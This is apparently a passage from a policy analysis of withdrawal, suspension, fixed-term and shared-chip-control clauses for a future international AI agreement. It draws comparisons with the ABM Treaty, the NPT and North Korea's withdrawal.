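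A state could defeat the bar by leaving before it applies, as five countries bordering Russia left the landmine convention before a war could block their withdrawal. A bar might therefore cause the early withdrawals it was meant to prevent. The leading state would have a particular advantage because it could learn of the milestone privately, complete its withdrawal and only then disclose the milestone. The disclosure would activate the duties for everyone else and bar them from leaving. Drafters could guard against this by releasing the other states if a state with frontier AI had left shortly before activation.

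Few governments would want to be bound by an agreement when the stakes were highest. They might accept a bar on withdrawal that lasted a fixed time and released them if a state outside the agreement reached the milestone. An open-ended bar would probably keep cautious states from joining.

### Cancelling the time served on a suspended notice

An AI agreement could let a party revoke its withdrawal notice but provide that a revoked or suspended notice has no further effect. A party that later decided to leave would have to serve a full new notice period and, if the agreement required a statement of events, write a new statement.

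This would not have affected the American withdrawal. It would have settled the 2003 argument over North Korea's dates, because North Korea's claim that it had only one day left would have contradicted the treaty's text. North Korea would also have had to give reasons from 2003 instead of 1993.

A state could respond by keeping a notice almost permanently in force. Under a twelve-month rule, it could revoke its notice on the last day and give another the next morning. It would never be more than a year from leaving, and on average only six months away. The treaty could prevent this by requiring a party that revokes a notice to wait a year before giving another.

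Governments would lose little by accepting the rule, which affects only those that want to save a partly elapsed notice period for later use. It might occasionally make bargaining harder. Under such a rule, North Korea could have refused in June 1993 to give up 91 days of notice and completed its withdrawal instead. Letting a government briefly postpone its withdrawal date, with the other parties' consent, would give negotiators time to finish a deal.

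### Fixed terms with renewal

A fixed term gives each government a date on which it can leave without claiming that its supreme interests are in danger. In return, the agreement can forbid or restrict withdrawal before that date. The Paris Agreement's three-year wait was a partial version of this rule. As Huikuri (2023) notes, it delayed the American withdrawal that President Trump announced in June 2017. The United States remained a party until November 2020, although Trump had said it would stop carrying out the agreement at once.

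Under five-year terms, the United States could have let the ABM Treaty expire in October 2002, four months later than it actually left, without citing any extraordinary event. North Korea would have had to remain in the NPT until March 2005. But North Korea and every other party could also have left in 1995, and some governments that have never come close to claiming an extraordinary event might have done so.

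Finke points out two ways to exploit an expiry date. Developers who expect the agreement to end can prepare to expand as soon as it does, and anyone who wants it to end knows when to lobby governments. A state approaching the milestone could also wait if the term was nearly over. To prevent that, the agreement could be extended automatically when the milestone was declared.

Forethought's draft treaty ties its term to the milestone in another way. It would set up an interim arrangement, to be replaced within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The disadvantage is that governments would negotiate the permanent terms after AGI had changed their relative power. The draft has no withdrawal article, so a state that wanted to leave earlier would have to rely on the general law of treaties.

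A long agreement can also make its own collapse more dangerous. In Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China halt improvements in AI software from about 2030 while they keep building data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, argues that such a deal should achieve its aims within a decade or two because it would probably fall apart if it had to last fifty years. The article cites New START, which Russia suspended before the treaty expired, as one example.

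Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates what might happen if the deal failed. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, each tenfold increase would make a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the runaway improvement would therefore be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the improvement would be about 600 times as fast. These figures are rough, but they suggest that drafters who let computing power accumulate should worry more about each renewal than about the one before. Scher and colleagues would let their Executive Council cap the production of AI chips, partly to stop states from stockpiling them and then withdrawing.

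Fixed terms may be the easiest of these options for governments to accept. A government that can't predict how AI will develop over the next thirty years may still be willing to commit for five.

### Temporary suspension instead of exit

A party that wants relief from one duty may not want to leave the whole agreement. Drafters could let it suspend that duty for 90 days while inspections continue. The duty would then resume unless the other parties agreed to an extension. To discourage casual use, the suspending party would need to give something up, such as some benefit of the agreement for a time.

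Russia offered the United States something similar in October 2001, when Putin proposed allowing missile tests for a set period under Russian observation. The United States refused because it wanted unrestricted testing, so a suspension clause would probably not have kept it in the ABM Treaty. North Korea invented its own suspension in 1993 and used it to limit inspections for years. A clause in the NPT could have made full inspections a condition of suspension, which would have forced North Korea to either admit the inspectors or leave the treaty.

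Suspension works well for trade because a government can lower a tariff again. But ninety days without a limit on AI training might be enough for a state to develop the system the agreement was meant to prevent. The state could then resume its duties on time and keep the system. Suspension would therefore be safest for duties such as reporting, where others can make up for the gap later, and most dangerous for the limits that a milestone activates. Governments would most want relief from those limits. Letting states suspend them would make the agreement easier to sign but leave it with little force.

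### Duties that outlast membership

The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves, as Huikuri notes. An AI agreement could similarly require a former party to keep admitting inspectors to the data centres it had while it was a member. This would go further than Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, because the duties would continue after withdrawal. The chip handover in Scher and colleagues' draft has a similar purpose but happens before the state leaves.

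If the ABM Treaty's ban on testing space-based weapons had lasted five years beyond withdrawal, it would have bound the United States until June 2007. Russia would have had a legal objection to any such test, but no court to take it to. If safeguards had continued after North Korea withdrew, they would have covered the Yongbyon reactor, and using its plutonium for a bomb would have been a violation. That might have made it harder for some governments to treat the matter as only a subject for negotiation. Inspectors would still have needed North Korea's permission to return.

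The Energy Charter rule works partly because investors can take a former party to arbitration. An AI agreement would probably have to rely on governments for enforcement, and they may prefer to negotiate. A departing state could also hide some of its chips, or copy its models and research before handing over the hardware. If it had its own chip industry, it might rebuild, which is why Scher and colleagues would control chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips.

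Handing over nearly every data centre would be a far harsher condition for leaving than any in the arms control treaties. A government facing it might do better to stay and cheat, or to refuse openly and keep its chips. Scher and colleagues would let the other parties use Protective Actions against it in either case, but if it left by the rules, it would have no AI industry to defend. Some governments would therefore not sign at all. A duty to admit inspectors for a few years after leaving would restrain a former party less but would be much easier to accept.

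### Shared control of the chips

Shared technical control would not depend on the departing state's cooperation in the same way. Scher and colleagues mention several possibilities they left out of Article XV. The United States and China could each hold the means to shut down the other's AI chips, chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the parties could place important data centres in third countries. Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project would give the leaders of all founding members access to switches that can shut down the project's data centres.

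Nothing comparable was possible in 2002, when most of the American missile defences that Russia objected to had not yet been built. The United States was unlikely to build defences that Moscow could switch off. Shared control would also have achieved little in North Korea, which had built its own reactor without foreign suppliers who could have retained some control over it.

A determined state could secretly build chips without the controls, or find a way to disable the controls before it announced its departure. Scher and colleagues think current monitoring technology probably has flaws that chip owners could exploit, so inspectors would have to be present until it improved. According to Astral Codex Ten, agreements based on tracking chips also stop working once someone can train dangerous AI on hardware small enough to hide.

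Forethought is most concerned that the other side might not use its power to shut down data centres. If the United States broke the Plan A deal and China shut down American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return and would suffer immediate economic damage. The United States might also have already moved its best models elsewhere. China might decide to join the race instead. Its threat would be credible only while its leaders remained convinced that the race was too dangerous, and new leaders might not share that view.

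Governments would probably find this the hardest option to accept. A party would have to give its main rival power over a large part of its economy, and trust the rival not to use that power in a dispute about something else.
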